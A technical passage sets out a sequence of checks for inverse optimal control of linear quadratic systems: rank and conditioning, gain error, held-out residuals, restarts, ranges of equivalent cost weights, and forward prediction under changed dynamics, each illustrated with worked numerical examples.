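The checks work best in a fixed order, starting with rank and conditioning, because comparing weights is meaningless if the data do not determine them. After scaling the states and inputs to comparable sizes, the user calculates the singular values of Σ̂ and treats any smaller than the likely data errors as zero. If fewer nonzero values remain than there are unknown weights, several costs fit the data. The singular vector for each zero value shows which weights can change together without affecting the fit.

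Full rank alone is not enough, so the user should also work out how accurate the data have to be. In the two-state example, small errors in the gain change the first weight by

Δq₁₁ ≈ 14Δk₁ − 1.7Δk₂

To find q₁₁ to within 10 per cent, the learner must know k₁ to within about 0.014, or 0.35 per cent. For larger systems, the user can add random errors as large as those of the sensors, repeat the whole calculation, and see how much the weights vary.

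The second check is the gain error. The user confirms that Q̂ is positive semidefinite and R̂ is positive definite, solves the Riccati equation with these matrices, and compares the resulting gain with the gain estimated by regression. Computing the gain from the learner's own Ŝ instead of the Riccati solution can hide a mismatch, as it did in the Poisson-jump experiments.

How much error is acceptable depends on whether the aim is to imitate the expert or to learn what the expert wants. In the scalar example, a learner with a gain of 3.1 instead of 3 imitates the expert very well, with a cost only 0.08 per cent higher, but the inferred q is nearly 14 per cent too high.

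The next check is to compute the optimality residuals on data that the learner has not used. These data should come from a separate movement, since neighbouring samples from one trajectory are nearly identical. Dividing the control residual by 2R̂ gives the difference between the observed and predicted inputs, which the user can compare with the sensor noise. If the sensors in the two-state example have independent errors of 0.01 in both states and the input, this difference should have a standard deviation of about 0.07. A much larger value, or one that depends on the time or the direction of movement, suggests a problem with the expert, the model or the assumed cost.

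The unused data also need to cover the states in which the learner will apply the cost. In a single recording at x = 1, the earlier nonlinear expert with u = −3x − x³ appeared to minimize a quadratic cost. At x = 2, the inferred cost 8x² + u² predicts an input of −8, but the expert applies −14. Small residuals still don't rule out every wrong assumption, since a model with an incorrect discount rate can fit the data perfectly.

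The fourth check is to restart the learner from other initial weights on the same data. If the restarts give different gains, at least some runs have not converged. If they give the same gain but different weights, the user has found several equivalent costs. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* shows that the expert's cost can be the sum of two equivalent costs. The equivalent costs form a convex set, so every cost between two different answers is also equivalent.

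Restarting a convex solver may return the same cost function each time. If so, it is more informative to find the smallest and largest value of each weight that the constraints allow than to rely on a single set of weights. In the two-state example with r = 1.5, q₁₁ can lie between 0.43 and 4.54, and q₂₂ between 3.88 and 15.38.

Finally, the user solves the forward problem for several equivalent costs under the new dynamics to test whether the remaining ambiguity affects the intended use. If the first entry of A in the two-state example rises from 2 to 3, the optimal gain is [4.65 5.88] for the true cost, and [4.65 5.81] and [4.66 5.99] for the costs at the two ends of the acceptable range. These gains differ by only a few per cent, so any of these costs would be adequate.

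On the double integrator, the same range of costs produced losses of up to 39 per cent. To make predictions for that system, a learner needs a justified restriction on Q or, better, observations of the expert controlling it.
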